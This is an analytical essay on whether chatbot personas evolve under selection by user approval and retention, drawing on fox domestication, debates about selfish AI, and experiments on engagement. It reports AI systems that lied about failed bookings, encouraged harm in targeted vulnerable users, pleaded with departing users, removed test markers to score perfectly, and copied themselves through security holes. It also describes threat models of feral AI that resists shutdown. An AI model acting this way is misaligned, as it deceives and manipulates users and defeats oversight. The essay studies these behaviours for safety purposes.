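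The quality of the selected problems was a poor predictor of what training would do. Of 96 Skill Self-Play updates on problems with verified answers, 60 did not make correct answers any more likely. Yang and colleagues propose freezing the updated model, comparing it with the current one on fresh questions, and adopting it only if it does better. They applied this test to 64 updates from each system. Without the test, the systems kept every update, and 47 to 77 per cent were harmful. The test reduced the harmful share of kept updates to 13 to 16 per cent, but it also rejected 13 to 22 per cent of the useful updates.

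Yang and colleagues also measure how much selection inflates a score. Agent0 and R-Zero sample several answers to a problem and use a well-supported one as the training target. When the researchers drew fresh answers from the same model, support for the chosen target dropped by 8.60 percentage points in Agent0 and 4.10 in R-Zero. The change was close to zero for targets chosen without looking at the answers used to measure their support. The researchers don't measure the inflation from choosing between whole models, but they prove that the winner's score is on average no lower than its true value.

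Yang and colleagues built a fuller system around the fresh test. Over ten rounds, with one of their four starting models, the system reached an average of 31.8 per cent on seven mathematics benchmarks, compared with 29.8 per cent without the test. A chatbot company could copy the method by running a second A/B test on the winner of the first. That would expose a variant that had won by luck, but not one that kept users by flattering them, because retention has no right answers to check against, as mathematics does.

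A rejected model can still have some fitness, as defined here, if it shapes a successor. The fuller system kept worked solutions from models it had rejected and used them to train later ones. Eight of ten models weaker than the current one supplied solutions that improved it.

### The Siberian foxes

The best-known case of rapid selection on behaviour began in 1959, when the Soviet geneticist Dmitry Belyaev set out to breed tame foxes in Novosibirsk. Trut, who took over the research, describes the method in *Early Canid Domestication* (1999). Belyaev started with 30 males and 100 vixens, most of them from a fur farm in Estonia. Once a month, experimenters offered each pup food by hand while trying to stroke it. They graded the foxes on tameness at sexual maturity, around seven or eight months, and bred only the tamest. In the years before Trut wrote, these were 4 or 5 per cent of males and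 about 20 per cent of females. The experimenters limited the foxes' other contact with people so that training could not explain the result.

By the sixth generation, the team had to add a top grade, the "domesticated elite", for foxes that whimpered for attention and licked the experimenters. Trut's later account in Scientific American, *Wild Foxes Can Be Transformed into Pets in a Few Generations*, puts the elite at 2 per cent of that generation. The elite made up 18 per cent of pups by the tenth generation, 35 per cent by the twentieth, and 70 to 80 per cent after 30 to 35 generations and 45,000 foxes.

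The breeder's equation makes this speed unsurprising. If the top 5 per cent of males and 20 per cent of females breed, the parents are on average about 1.7 standard deviations tamer than their generation. Trut reports that genes accounted for about 35 per cent of the variation in foxes' defensive reactions to an experimenter. Multiplying the two figures, with 35 per cent as the heritability, gives a response of 0.6 standard deviations per generation, or about 3.6 over six generations. This is only a rough check, because the breeding shares come from later years and selection can use up variation, but the estimate is of the same order as the change in the five-round chatbot example.

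The title in Scientific American is misleading in one respect, because the founding foxes weren't wild. Trut wrote in 1999 that they were tamer than their wild relatives. Lord, Larson and colleagues (2019), in *The History of Farm Foxes Undermines the Animal Domestication Syndrome*, traced them to fur farms on Prince Edward Island in eastern Canada, where breeders had kept foxes since the late nineteenth century. Rando and colleagues (2024), in *Missing history of a modern domesticate*, date the first record of captive-bred red foxes to 1896 in the same region. People who knew the island's foxes described them as unusually friendly. In 1928 a Canadian promoter sent 65 pairs to Russia to start an industry there.

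Lord and colleagues conclude that Belyaev selected on variation that the founders already had. *Genotyping-By-Sequencing (GBS) Detects Genetic Structure and Confirms Behavioral QTL*, a genetic study of the same foxes, draws the same conclusion from the fast response in the first ten generations. Belyaev's work with other animals also suggests this. His team got marked changes in behaviour within 13 generations from rats that already lived around people. He also tried wild river otters, but few bred in captivity and he gave up.

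Researchers disagree more sharply about whether breeding for tameness also changed the foxes' bodies. Belyaev believed that breeding for tameness alone would bring out other features common in domestic animals, such as floppy ears, curled tails and white patches, which biologists call the domestication syndrome. Trut reported that such traits began to appear in the eighth to tenth generations. But Lord and colleagues found that several of them, including white patches, had existed on the Canadian farms before anyone bred the foxes for tameness. White patches did become more common, appearing in 12 per cent of the selected foxes and 1 per cent of the unselected ones. Ears that were slow to stand up appeared in 0.23 per cent of the selected foxes and 0.17 per cent of the unselected ones. Lord and colleagues found no data on whether the tamer selected foxes were the ones with the patches or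 curled tails, as Belyaev's theory would predict.

Drift, meaning chance changes in how common a gene is, could account for some of the differences. The population had passed through at least three bottlenecks, when a small number of animals founded the island farms, the Russian industry and finally the experiment. Trut considered and rejected a related explanation, inbreeding, because her team had mated the foxes to avoid it and because some of the new traits were dominant, so no founder could have carried them unseen. Those are good reasons to reject inbreeding, but they do not rule out drift.

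Wright and colleagues (2020), in *Defining the Domestication Syndrome*, dispute the wider attack on the syndrome. They grant that the points about the foxes' origins have some merit but consider the criteria for a domestication trait too restrictive. Lord, Larson and Karlsson, in *Brain Size Does Not Rescue Domestication Syndrome*, replied that nobody has yet tested the syndrome rigorously. The foxes' tameness is not in doubt, but it is now uncertain whether selecting for it brought the other traits along. Anyone who expects selection for warmth to bring flattery with it therefore needs evidence from chatbots rather than from foxes.

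### What a few rounds can change

Belyaev's foxes became friendly quickly because some friendliness was already there. Domestication generally seems to change behaviour in this way. *Welfare of American mink, red and Arctic foxes, raccoon dog and chinchilla*, a review of animals on fur farms, reports that domestication usually changes how readily an animal does something but leaves the species' basic behaviour in place. Researchers who bred red junglefowl, the ancestors of chickens, for less fear of humans got calmer birds that still wanted to perch and bathe in dust.

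Warmth, flattery and a habit of ending on a question could plausibly change in the same way. A pretrained network can already produce all three, and variants will differ in how often they do. If the traits are heritable, developers have enough users and selection consistently favours the traits, five rounds could make them much more frequent on average.

Selection between finished models is unlikely to produce a complex new adaptation in a few rounds. For example, a chatbot might notice when a particular user was losing interest, remember what had brought that user back before, and save it for the right moment. This takes several abilities that work together, and selection would have to accumulate them over successive rounds. Arthur's combination lock has 23 letter wheels. If every wheel starts on a wrong letter and each variant differs from its parent by one letter, five rounds can set at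 most five wheels correctly, however many variants compete in each round. Training doesn't have this limit because it adjusts a network's weights millions of times within a single round. If such a chatbot appeared after only five rounds, its training and its designers' intentions would be much more likely explanations than users' choices between finished versions.

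## Whether selection by people who look ahead is still evolution

Developers can look ahead when they make a new variant, by predicting what it will do well, and when they choose between finished variants, by aiming for a long-run result. Either can happen without the other. Belyaev set out to breed tame foxes, but he had no influence over the genetic differences that made some pups tamer than others.

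The psychologist Donald Campbell, who made the phrase "blind variation" well known in 1960, used it to mean that a variant's usefulness doesn't make it more likely to arise. Blind variation doesn't have to be random. A radar beam that sweeps the whole sky in a fixed order is blind because it doesn't turn towards the aircraft. Campbell also thought that anyone who goes beyond what they already know has to try things blindly. So a person can be sighted about one trait and blind about another. A developer who trains ten variants to be warm can be fairly sure that they will be warm, but may have no idea which will flatter people.

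The two kinds of blindness give four combinations:

| | Nobody plans the choice | Someone chooses with an aim |
|---|---|---|
| **Variants arise blindly** | RNA copying errors in a test tube | Belyaev's foxes |
| **People make variants on purpose** | Rival chatbots gaining and losing users | A developer keeping the variant closest to its written specification |

Chatbot personas are mostly in the bottom row. People disagree about the column, and the answer affects which traits we should expect to spread.

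### Hendrycks's argument from competition

Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, argues that competition will leave developers much less choice. His premises are that natural selection tends to produce selfish behaviour and that it may become a dominant force in AI development, because companies and armed forces that hold back will lose to those that don't. He concludes that the most influential AI agents will probably be selfish. This could happen even if some developers manage to build altruistic agents, since others would build less altruistic ones that outcompete them.

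*The Selfish Machine?*, by the philosophers Boudry and Friederich, summarises Dan Hendrycks's case that AI meets Lewontin's conditions for natural selection. He argues that there are many AI systems, that they will differ in fitness, and that developers will keep and copy some of their features more than others.

*An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), which draws heavily on Hendrycks's paper, uses "selfish" to describe traits that expand AIs' influence at the expense of humans. By this definition, an AI that helps people build a more intelligent but less interpretable successor has behaved selfishly, because people lose some control, whether or not the AI intended that.

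Hendrycks explains why such traits would win by comparing an agent told never to break the law with one told not to get caught breaking it. They usually act the same way, but the second does better whenever it can profit from an offence that nobody would detect. Human checks would weaken at the same time, because a company that has checked an AI's work for months without finding anything to correct will want to stop paying for the checks. In his scenario, having few generations wouldn't slow this down for long, since AIs that rewrite their own code could eventually change hundreds or thousands of times an hour.

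Some of the scenario is close to what has happened with personas. In a hypothetical story, Hendrycks imagines agents that become so much a part of users' personal lives that people find it hard to switch them off, and others that take on human traits that appeal to our compassion. Users who protest against a persona's retirement can likewise make it hard for the developer to switch it off, even if the persona wants nothing. But a protest alone doesn't make the persona selfish in the sense above. It would also have to gain its influence at people's expense, and users who protest generally believe that the persona was good for them.

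### Boudry and Friederich's reply

Boudry and Friederich accept that AI development can meet Lewontin's conditions. Their complaint is that plenty of processes meet them without producing anything selfish.

They start from a framework in Godfrey-Smith's 2009 book, *Darwinian Populations and Natural Selection*. He places populations in a "Darwinian space" instead of simply sorting them into those that evolve by natural selection and those that don't. The dimensions of this space include how faithfully individuals are copied, whether small changes in an individual make small differences to its success, and how far success depends on the individual's own features rather than luck. Most animals are close to the standard case, with abundant small variations and copying that is very accurate but not perfect. Most computer viruses are marginal because they spread but don't mutate. Empires are also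 marginal because they can grow at their rivals' expense without having anything that clearly counts as offspring.

Personas would be some way from the standard case on all three of those dimensions. Copying is exact while a company serves the same weights, but much less exact when it trains a successor. Small changes can have large effects, as when one line in a system prompt changes how the model handles every query. And a persona may do well because the model behind it is cheap or good at programming, rather than because of the persona's own traits.

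Boudry and Friederich also think natural selection weakens when lineages mix. An animal gets its genes from its parents, so its ancestry forms a branching tree, but AI companies borrow ideas from each other, and some publish their models for anyone to build on. This is the weakest part of the reply. Bacteria regularly take up genes from unrelated bacteria, and Open Forum's *The evolution of AI* points out that they can acquire antibiotic resistance this way without waiting for the right mutation. Borrowing may therefore speed up adaptation. But it also makes tracing which persona descends from which much harder, and anyone who wants to apply the Price equation needs that information.

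Boudry and Friederich also expect AI to change in large leaps. Aircraft engineers have relied on trial and error, but they have also understood enough aerodynamics to make big changes and predict roughly what would happen. AI engineers can likewise replace a whole design at once. Frequent leaps like these could push a persona past Arthur's error threshold.

Boudry and Friederich's most important point is that an intelligent chooser would decide what the process selected for even if variation were completely random. Many breeds of dog are meek and obedient because people killed aggressive dogs or refused to breed from them. The dogs varied, passed on their dispositions and left different numbers of puppies, so Lewontin's conditions held, but the result was close to the opposite of selfishness. Hendrycks sets aside the difference between natural and artificial selection because it has little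 theoretical importance in biology. Boudry and Friederich agree that the conditions can hold under either kind of selection, but they think the kind of selection is decisive for which traits spread. On their reading, Hendrycks establishes natural selection in a broad sense that includes dog breeding and then draws a conclusion that follows only for blind selection.

I would put the strength of this objection differently for the two halves of Hendrycks's argument.

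 It defeats the inference from Lewontin's conditions to selfishness, but it leaves open whether competition will let developers choose as they would like.

Boudry and Friederich take up that question by looking at other dangerous technologies. Airlines compete fiercely, yet flying has become much safer, because passengers care about safety and regulators insist on it. Pan Am's security failures before the Lockerbie bombing of 1988 led to costly settlements that contributed to its bankruptcy. Competition can therefore select for safety. But users punish flattering chatbots less reliably than passengers punish unsafe airlines. Everyone can see that a plane crash is bad, while a person flattered into a bad decision by a chatbot may never connect the decision to the flattery, and may rate the conversation highly.

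Boudry and Friederich call today's AI systems domesticated, meaning that people control their reproduction. GPT-4 did not bring about GPT-5 by making slightly different copies of itself that competed in the wild. Domesticated AIs aren't necessarily safe, since an army could breed them to be lethal, just as people have bred dogs to fight. Domestication also comes in degrees. House cats are only partly domesticated by this definition, because most of them choose their own mates.

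They do agree with Hendrycks about one case. If AIs went feral, copying themselves without supervision and competing for computing power and money, many generations of selection could produce agents that seek dominance and resist being switched off. But they add that highly intelligent AIs might plan their own evolution, so even this selection might not be blind.

### The exchange in PNAS

In a 2026 paper on "evolvable AI" in the Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences (PNAS), the biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels make much the same distinction under different names. According to the abstract in The Living Library's *Evolvable AI*, people set the fitness criteria and control reproduction in "breeder" scenarios, while in "ecosystem" scenarios selection arises from an open environment. Tierra, a computer world in which small programs copy themselves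 and compete for memory and processing time, is an example of an ecosystem scenario. Parasites and arms races appeared in it without anyone selecting for them.

In *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, Boudry answers objections to comparing AIs with domestic animals. One objection is that farmers bred animals for traits that don't affect control, such as fur colour or the taste of milk, whereas developers will select AIs for cognitive capacity and so close the cognitive gap that keeps people in charge. Boudry replies that programmers have improved chess computers for decades without making them any harder to control.

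Another objection is that many people, including users, hobbyists and competitors, shape the fitness of openly available models, which Müller, Steels and Szathmáry write "looks less like husbandry and more like ecology". A company may select for docility while the platforms that use its model select for engagement or virality. Boudry answers that people are still doing the choosing, even if there are many of them and their tastes differ. Thousands of people produced medieval crops and dog breeds without a central programme, often without thinking about it, and they got different breeds because they wanted different things. He compares AIs selected for engagement to cigarettes, which companies designed to be addictive. The harm is real, but it comes from people seeking profit.

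Boudry condensed the essay into a commentary for PNAS, and Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) responded in the same journal with *Reply to Boudry*. They argue that even controlled breeding can go wrong, because people will have to judge increasingly complex AIs by their behaviour. They think this "phenotypic" evaluation limits how well anyone can test for rare catastrophic failures. Simple arithmetic supports this. If a persona does something disastrous in one conversation in 100,000, a test of 10,000 conversations has about a 90 per cent chance of missing it, yet a service with a hundred million conversations a day would produce about a thousand such cases in that time.

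They also cite experiments in which AI systems copied themselves without explicit prompting, and others in which AI systems exploited security holes to make unauthorised copies. They say this behaviour did not result from evolution but could allow a transition to the ecosystem scenario. They appeal to the precautionary principle, under which a lack of scientific certainty is no reason to delay preventing serious or irreversible harm.

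In *What Does AI Want?*, Boudry answers that breeders have always selected for traits they could observe. For thousands of years they chose dogs by looks and behaviour without knowing any genetics. This is true but less reassuring than he suggests, because his own paper with Friederich mentions domesticated crops, including potatoes, that turned poisonous when breeding reactivated a dormant gene. He also objects that people who invoke precaution tend to ignore the downsides of going without a technology, such as nuclear energy, though he does support a ban on releasing self-replicating AIs.

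The two sides therefore agree that blind evolution of AIs would be dangerous, and disagree mostly about how close it is. In a letter to the same journal, *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, Rana and Singh (2026) find the distinction between breeder and ecosystem useful but say regulators can't apply it until someone turns it into measurable thresholds.

Most persona selection is a form of breeding, because companies train the variants, test them and decide which to retire. Users who tried to train their own copy of GPT-4o took some control from OpenAI, but they were acting as amateur breeders, since the persona did not copy itself. The closest thing to an ecosystem is the text people post online, because no developer decides which chatbot conversations they share. Developers can still filter that text before training on it.

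But calling persona selection "breeding" doesn't settle what it will produce. Boudry writes that people breed engagement-seeking AIs for traits the breeders value. A company that selects for retention values retention, but it may not value flattery or know that flattery is one of the things keeping its users.

### What Darwin called unconscious selection

In *On the Origin of Species*, Darwin separated methodical selection, in which a breeder has a distinct goal, from unconscious selection, in which people keep and breed from the best animals they have. He wrote that someone who keeps pointers wants good dogs and breeds from the best of them, but doesn't expect to alter the breed permanently. Over a century or more, many owners doing this could alter it a great deal.

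His best example is a pair of sheep flocks. Two English farmers, Mr Buckley and Mr Burgess, each kept sheep of the breeder Robert Bakewell's stock and bred them for more than fifty years without bringing in other blood. By the end, the two flocks looked like different varieties. Each farmer knew which sheep he liked and why he was keeping them, but neither had planned the difference.

Boudry and Friederich mention unconscious selection only briefly, as a step in Darwin's argument from pigeon fanciers to nature, but it deserves more attention here because retention targets fit it well in several respects. Users go back to a chatbot because they liked the last conversation, and hardly any are trying to influence the next model. A product team keeps the variant with higher retention because its job is to raise retention. If flattery helps retention a little in each round, successive models could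 become much more flattering even though everyone involved made only reasonable short-term choices.

In one way, a retention test gives a team less information than Darwin's farmers had. A farmer looked at the whole sheep and would have noticed if it had started to limp. A team can compare two retention rates without reading any conversations, so it can find that variant B kept 0.4 percentage points more of its users without discovering that B did so by agreeing with them more often.

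The fit is also poor because companies write specifications. A developer that rejects variants for breaking its written rules is doing methodical selection, while its use of retention figures is unconscious selection. Traits that the specification covers and the company measures should stay near their targets, while unmentioned traits that affect whether people return should change. Suppose false praise and closing questions both make users more likely to return, but the specification forbids false praise and doesn't mention how chatbots end their answers. False praise should then stay about as common as before, while closing questions should become more common. If unmentioned traits changed no more than the others over several models, unconscious selection would be a poor explanation.

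Unconscious selection also depends on ignorance, which may not last. The farmers could not compare their flocks with the sheep of fifty years earlier, but a company can keep its old models and put the same questions to all of them. Since OpenAI's experience with the flattering GPT-4o in 2025, every large developer has also known that approval from users can hide sycophancy. A company that keeps selecting for retention without checking for sycophancy has made a choice, even if it would prefer a different result.

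The computer scientist Joanna Bryson makes a related objection, that evolutionary language about AI obscures the responsibility of engineers. AI systems are artefacts, and people decide to build, test and sell them. "The persona evolved to be flattering" leaves those people out. The objection works against anybody who uses evolution as an excuse, but it doesn't show that the evolutionary account is false, and the account can help to identify the people responsible. If flattery spread because a company promoted whichever variant had the best retention, responsibility lies partly with whoever chose that measure, and with whoever could have added another and didn't. An explanation that mentions only "the designers" may wrongly suggest that somebody designed the flattery on purpose.

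### Sorting variants and altering them

A developer that wants a warmer chatbot often trains its existing model to be warmer instead of choosing between variants.

Lewontin drew the relevant contrast in the 1980s. In what he called variational evolution, a population changes because some of its members leave more descendants than others, and no individual has to change. In transformational evolution, each member changes. Stars are the usual example. The stars in a cluster become redder over time because each one ages, and no process removes the blue ones in favour of the red. (Massive blue stars do burn out sooner, so even this example isn't perfectly clean.)

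Cultural change often mixes the two. In *Culture and the Evolutionary Process* (1985), Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson use the term "guided variation" for the process in which people learn a practice from others, improve it through their own experience and pass on the improved version. A cook learns her mother's recipe, finds it needs less salt, and teaches her daughter the less salty version. The recipe has changed without anyone choosing between cooks. In the Price equation, guided variation is a form of transmission bias.

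The distinction can be tested. Selection requires differences between variants, and if the spread between them doubles, the breeder's equation gives twice the response, other things being equal. Guided variation doesn't depend on the spread, because a developer can add a point of warmth to ten identical variants as easily as to ten different ones. So if a company's personas moved in the same direction at about the same rate however much its candidates differed, guided variation would be the better explanation.

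Training on user ratings falls between selection and design. It changes a model instead of choosing among finished ones, but what users liked determines the direction of the change, and the developer can be as unaware of the result as Darwin's farmers were.

Altering is also fast. In a statement on the PNAS paper, the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research says that evolvable AI could inherit acquired traits and improve by design, without waiting for a useful random mutation. Steels calls the potential speed "deeply alarming".

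### Faster search and the wrong target

Lo and Zhao (2026) work out how much faster in *Adapting the Process of Adaptation*. They imagine lineages whose members choose between two actions, *a* and *b*. In each generation, the environment is in one state with probability *p* and otherwise in a second state. Action *a* succeeds only in the first state, and *b* only in the second. Members whose action fails leave no offspring. Because all members face the same state, a lineage that always chose *a* would eventually die out. The lineage that grows fastest in the long run chooses *a* with probability *p*.

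If a lineage chooses *a* with some other probability *f*, it grows more slowly. Lo and Zhao call the loss its growth regret:

R_p(f) = p log(p/f) + (1 − p) log((1 − p)/(1 − f))

The regret is zero when *f* equals *p*, and for small errors it roughly quadruples when the error doubles.

In their numerical example, *p* suddenly rises from 0.4 to 0.6. One individual in 10,000 already behaves in the new best way, and all the others still choose *a* with probability 0.4. The population can then adapt by three mechanisms:

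- **Darwinian evolution.** Nobody's inherited behaviour changes. The rare lineage grows faster until it has replaced the common one.
- **Lamarckian evolution.** Members of the common lineage also learn, and pass on what they have learned. In the example they close 10 per cent of the remaining gap in each generation.
- **Agent-directed evolution.** Before learning, the common lineage also generates variants of its behaviour. Each variant closes a random share of the gap, up to half in the example, and an evaluator keeps the best one. The agent decides how many variants to try.

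In Lo and Zhao's simulations, Darwinian evolution took an average of 145 generations to reduce regret to 1 per cent of its starting level, and Lamarckian evolution took 22. Agent-directed evolution took 6.2 generations when the agent tried one variant per generation and 3.9 when it tried ten.

Lo and Zhao prove that the three mechanisms always come in this order over the long run if learning is effective enough. In the example, learning has to close more than about 8 per cent of the gap per generation. When it closed only 1 per cent, Lamarckian evolution took 223 generations, longer than Darwinian evolution. Slow learning delays the rare lineage's takeover because it improves the common lineage just enough to weaken the rare one's advantage.

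The way companies develop personas is closest to the third mechanism, and their employees do most of what the agent does in the model. They make variants on purpose, keep the best and train it further. If the model is a fair guide, a few generations are enough for a large change, and most of that change comes from altering the behaviour. But in the model every variant moves in the right direction, which is a strong assumption to make about changes to a chatbot's character.

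The assumption matters most when the evaluator is wrong. In Theorem 5, Lo and Zhao suppose that search, evaluation and learning are all directed at the same mistaken target. The agent approaches that target exactly as fast as it would the right one, and trying more variants gets it there sooner. It improves throughout by the evaluator's measure, but its true regret settles above zero, at a level that depends on how far off the target was.

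The theorem isn't about personas, but a loose translation shows what it could mean for them. Suppose *f* is the share of users' doubtful claims that a chatbot endorses. It starts at 0.4, the best value is 0.6, and the ratings are highest at 0.85. True regret falls from 0.081 to zero as *f* rises to 0.6, then climbs to 0.183 as *f* reaches 0.85. That is more than twice the starting regret, yet the ratings would improve throughout. If the ratings had been highest at 0.7, the final regret would be only 0.023, below where it started. A slightly wrong target can therefore still be worth pursuing, but a badly wrong one may look just as good in the early rounds.

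Lo and Zhao give a real example from the Darwin Gödel Machine, a system in which AI agents rewrite their own code and people's benchmarks determine which versions are kept. One agent was tested for hallucinated tool use, meaning false claims to have used a tool. It got a perfect score by removing the markers the test used to detect them.

The theorem's more hopeful result is that the rare lineage that behaved correctly all along eventually takes over, because natural selection in the model acts on real success, not the evaluator's judgment. This can be very slow. With a mistaken target of 0.7, the searching lineage would typically get within 0.01 of the target in about eight generations, while the correct lineage would need about 400 generations to grow from one in 10,000 to half the population. With a target of 0.85, the correct lineage would need about 50 generations, because the larger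 error gives it a larger advantage. Both are too slow to be much help to people who talk to a line of chatbots with five generations.

The market can correct mistakes in the ratings used for training only under two conditions, and either may fail for chatbots. First, at least one lineage must behave correctly, and there might be none if every company trained on similar ratings. Second, commercial success must reward the right behaviour. If users prefer a chatbot that endorses too many of their claims, and keep paying for it, the market will reward the same mistake as the ratings instead of correcting it.

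### When looking ahead protects people

Foresight protects people only from the traits they foresee. A company can understand retention well, predict it accurately and select for it skillfully. But if flattery helps raise retention, the company will also be selecting for flattery, and may foresee that no more than Buckley and Burgess foresaw the changes in their sheep.

Boudry and Friederich doubt that selfish AIs would have an advantage as long as people select by criteria that are unrelated or opposed to those of blind selection. The human criteria they list include profit incentives, consumer satisfaction, regulation and safety protocols. For personas, profit incentives and consumer satisfaction may well be related to the unwanted trait. A company has to check whether they are, and act if so.

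A company could select for retention without also selecting for flattery by ranking its variants on both. Suppose it measures each trait in standard deviations, and the correlation between them is *r*. If it ranks the variants by retention minus *k* times flattery, the selection on flattery is proportional to *r* − *k*, so setting *k* equal to *r* removes it. If the traits follow bell curves, the company then keeps √(1 − r²) of the progress on retention that it would have made by selecting on retention alone.

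With a correlation of 0.3, the company would keep about 95 per cent of its progress on retention after removing the selection for flattery, so the loss seems small. With a correlation of 0.8, it would keep only 60 per cent. The calculation requires a measure of flattery that doesn't come from the flattered users, and it covers only the choice between finished variants. If user ratings are also making each variant more flattering during training, the company has to correct the ratings separately.

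It also needs someone with the authority to reject a variant that users like, as OpenAI eventually did with the flattering GPT-4o. Hendrycks's argument from competition is strongest here. A company that gives up a twentieth of its progress can probably keep up with rivals that give up nothing, but it may not if it gives up two-fifths. The pressure to stop checking for flattery would therefore be strongest where flattery does most to bring users back.

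## Experiments on choosing chatbots by approval and retention

Researchers can measure how much flattery or warmth brings people back to a chatbot by giving different variants to different people and comparing the results. Several groups have done this, one of them with users of a commercial app. Variants clearly differ in how attached people become to them. It is less clear whether a company that chose by approval or retention would end up with the variants that elicit more attachment, partly because the winning variant in a test usually differs from the others in many ways at once.

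### Selection of a trait and selection for it

The philosopher Elliott Sober used a child's toy to introduce a distinction for this problem in *The Nature of Selection* (1984). The toy holds balls of several sizes on a stack of perforated levels, with smaller holes towards the bottom. Balls of the same size are the same colour. When a child shakes the toy, only the smallest balls, which happen to be green, reach the bottom. Sober says there was selection *of* green balls but selection *for* small size. The balls got through the holes because they were small, and the same balls would have reached the bottom if they had been painted another colour.

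In the earlier example, a company chose a variant for its speed, and that variant also happened to be the warmest. This was selection for speed but only selection of warmth.

Because a company running an A/B test assigns users to chatbot variants at random, it can be confident that something about the winning variant kept more of them. But the test doesn't show which of the variant's traits was responsible. Finding that out requires comparing variants that differ in only one trait, and these are hard to make because training that changes one trait often changes others.

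### Chai's tests on live users

Chai Research runs an app on which people talk to chatbots that play friends, mentors or fictional characters. *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (Irvine, Boubert and colleagues, 2023) describes how the company used its users' behaviour to choose replies. Chai started with GPT-J, an openly available model with 6 billion weights, and fine-tuned it on novels because ordinary conversation data made it bland. For each user message, the model wrote four possible replies. A smaller network, called a reward model, scored them, and the app showed the highest-scoring one. The model's weights stayed the same after fine-tuning, so Chai was comparing different ways of choosing among one model's replies.

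Chai trained the reward models on 50 million partial conversations. One predicted whether the user would carry on talking after a reply. Another predicted whether the user would accept the reply or press a button to get a different one. A third predicted whether the user would both accept the reply and carry on talking. Chai tested each reward model on a separate group of new users for thirty days and compared these groups with one that had no reward model. Each group in the retention tests had at least 10,000 people.

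| What the reward model predicted | Change in conversation length | Change in 30-day retention |
|---|---|---|
| The user carries on talking | +23.6% | +12.1% |
| The user doesn't ask for another reply | +3.6% | +24.7% |
| Both | +16.8% | +30.3% |

These are relative changes, so if 10 per cent of users were still active after a month without a reward model, the best one would raise this to about 13 per cent. Each retention figure has a margin of error of about 4.5 points, so the order of the last two is uncertain.

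The reward model that produced the longest conversations did least to bring people back. Chai normally tested a new reward model for about twelve hours, measuring only conversation length, and ran a retention test only if the model beat the previous best. Under that rule, Chai would probably never have run a retention test on the second reward model in the table, although its effect on retention was about twice that of the first.

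Star ratings were also a poor guide. Users gave four stars, the top mark, to 84 per cent of the messages they rated. A reward model trained to favour four-star replies lengthened conversations by only about 1 per cent, well within the margin of error. One trained to favour replies with three or more stars lengthened conversations by about 10 per cent, which suggests that avoiding bad replies mattered more than finding excellent ones.

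In Sober's terms, Chai selected for replies that got a certain reaction, but Irvine and colleagues don't report what those replies were like. They may have been warmer, more flirtatious, more suspenseful or more coherent. I suspect coherence explains a good deal of the gain in retention, because people are likely to ask for another reply when the first one makes no sense. The paper also comes from Chai and reads like a draft, with an X where some numbers should be. It is good evidence that the way a chatbot chooses its replies can affect retention, but it provides very little evidence about attachment.

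Chai later held contests between models submitted by outside developers. These contests are the closest thing to a large population of competing personas. Ranking the entries could show which ones users preferred, but determining whether the personas evolved would also require knowing which entries developers had built from earlier winners.

### Replies to a goodbye

A chatbot can prolong a conversation without making it more enjoyable. For *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (2025), De Freitas and colleagues tested how six companion apps, including Character.ai, Talkie and PolyBuzz, responded when a user tried to leave. A GPT model played the user, and after the app had replied four times, the researchers sent a goodbye such as "I think I'll log off now". They collected 200 replies to these goodbyes from each app and sorted the manipulative tactics they found into six types. In some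 replies, the chatbot suggested that leaving would hurt it. In others, it pressed the user with questions or ignored the goodbye.

Choosing chatbot variants by conversation length could favour those that plead with users to stay, even if the pleading made people less attached to the chatbot and less likely to open the app the next day. In its simplest form, Chai's first rule counted a reply as engaging if the user answered it at all, so a plea to stay would count even if the user's answer was irritated.

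However, finding such replies in an app doesn't show that selection produced them. A designer may have asked for a clingy character, or the model may have learned the behaviour from fiction, in which friends and lovers often beg each other to stay.

### Training on approval from simulated users

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, tested what happens when a company trains a model on approval from users who are easy to mislead. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small Meta model that already had safety training, and used other language models to play the users and rate its replies. They trained the model on the conversations with the best and worst ratings, collected new conversations from the retrained model, and repeated this until the ratings stopped improving. Each round started from the previous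 round's weights, and in that respect the experiment is closer to evolution over several generations than an A/B test is.

In one setting, users asked the model to book something, such as a flight, but the booking tool returned an error. Users couldn't see the error and tended to give bad ratings when the model mentioned it, so the model learned to tell them that the booking had gone through. In another setting, which resembled therapy, users said they badly wanted to do something harmful and gave good ratings to replies that supported them. The model learned to encourage drug use, theft and violence. Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds.

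Not all users of a therapy chatbot would probably reward such encouragement, so the researchers reduced the share who did. Even when only 2 per cent did, the model learned to identify these users from the information it had about them and to encourage them, while giving everyone else appropriate advice. On standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity, this model scored no differently from the original.

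A company could easily select such a variant without noticing. Suppose the variant raises one-week retention from 40 to 60 per cent among the vulnerable 2 per cent of users and changes nothing for the rest. Overall retention then rises by 0.4 percentage points, which is far too large to be measurement noise with a million users in each arm. The company would see a small but real improvement, and would find nothing wrong if it also ran a standard test for sycophancy.

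In the booking experiment, training selected for any behavior that kept users from finding out about the error, and lying was only one such behavior. Williams and colleagues used another model to remove harmful conversations from the training data. This stopped the chatbot from learning to lie about bookings, but it learned to talk users out of booking, for example by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather. A company that bans one trait may therefore get another that has the same effect on users and may be harder to spot. Adding ordinary safety data didn't help much either, even when it made up three-quarters of the training data.

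The main limitation is that the researchers decided what their simulated users would reward. They argue that at least a small minority of real people would give similar feedback, which is plausible, but the experiment doesn't measure how large that minority is. It does show that a chatbot can learn through training to identify and exploit such people if they exist.

### Agreement, warmth and accuracy

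Experiments with real people suggest that the taste for agreement extends beyond a vulnerable minority. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports three, with 2,405 participants in total. In one, 800 people recalled a real conflict with someone and discussed it over eight turns with a chatbot that either endorsed or disapproved of what they had done. Those who got the endorsing version said they were 13 per cent more likely to return with similar questions. They were also about 25 per cent more convinced that they had been in the right and about 10 per cent less willing to repair the relationship.

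Another experiment comes close to repainting the balls in Sober's example, because it varied agreement and manner separately. In it, 804 people imagined being in a dispute and read a single reply, which either endorsed them or disapproved, in either a warm or a neutral, machine-like manner. Endorsement again made people say they were more likely to return, but warm wording had no detectable effect on this. If a company chose between these four versions by people's stated intention to return, it would be selecting for agreement, and a warm manner would spread only if it happened to come with agreement.

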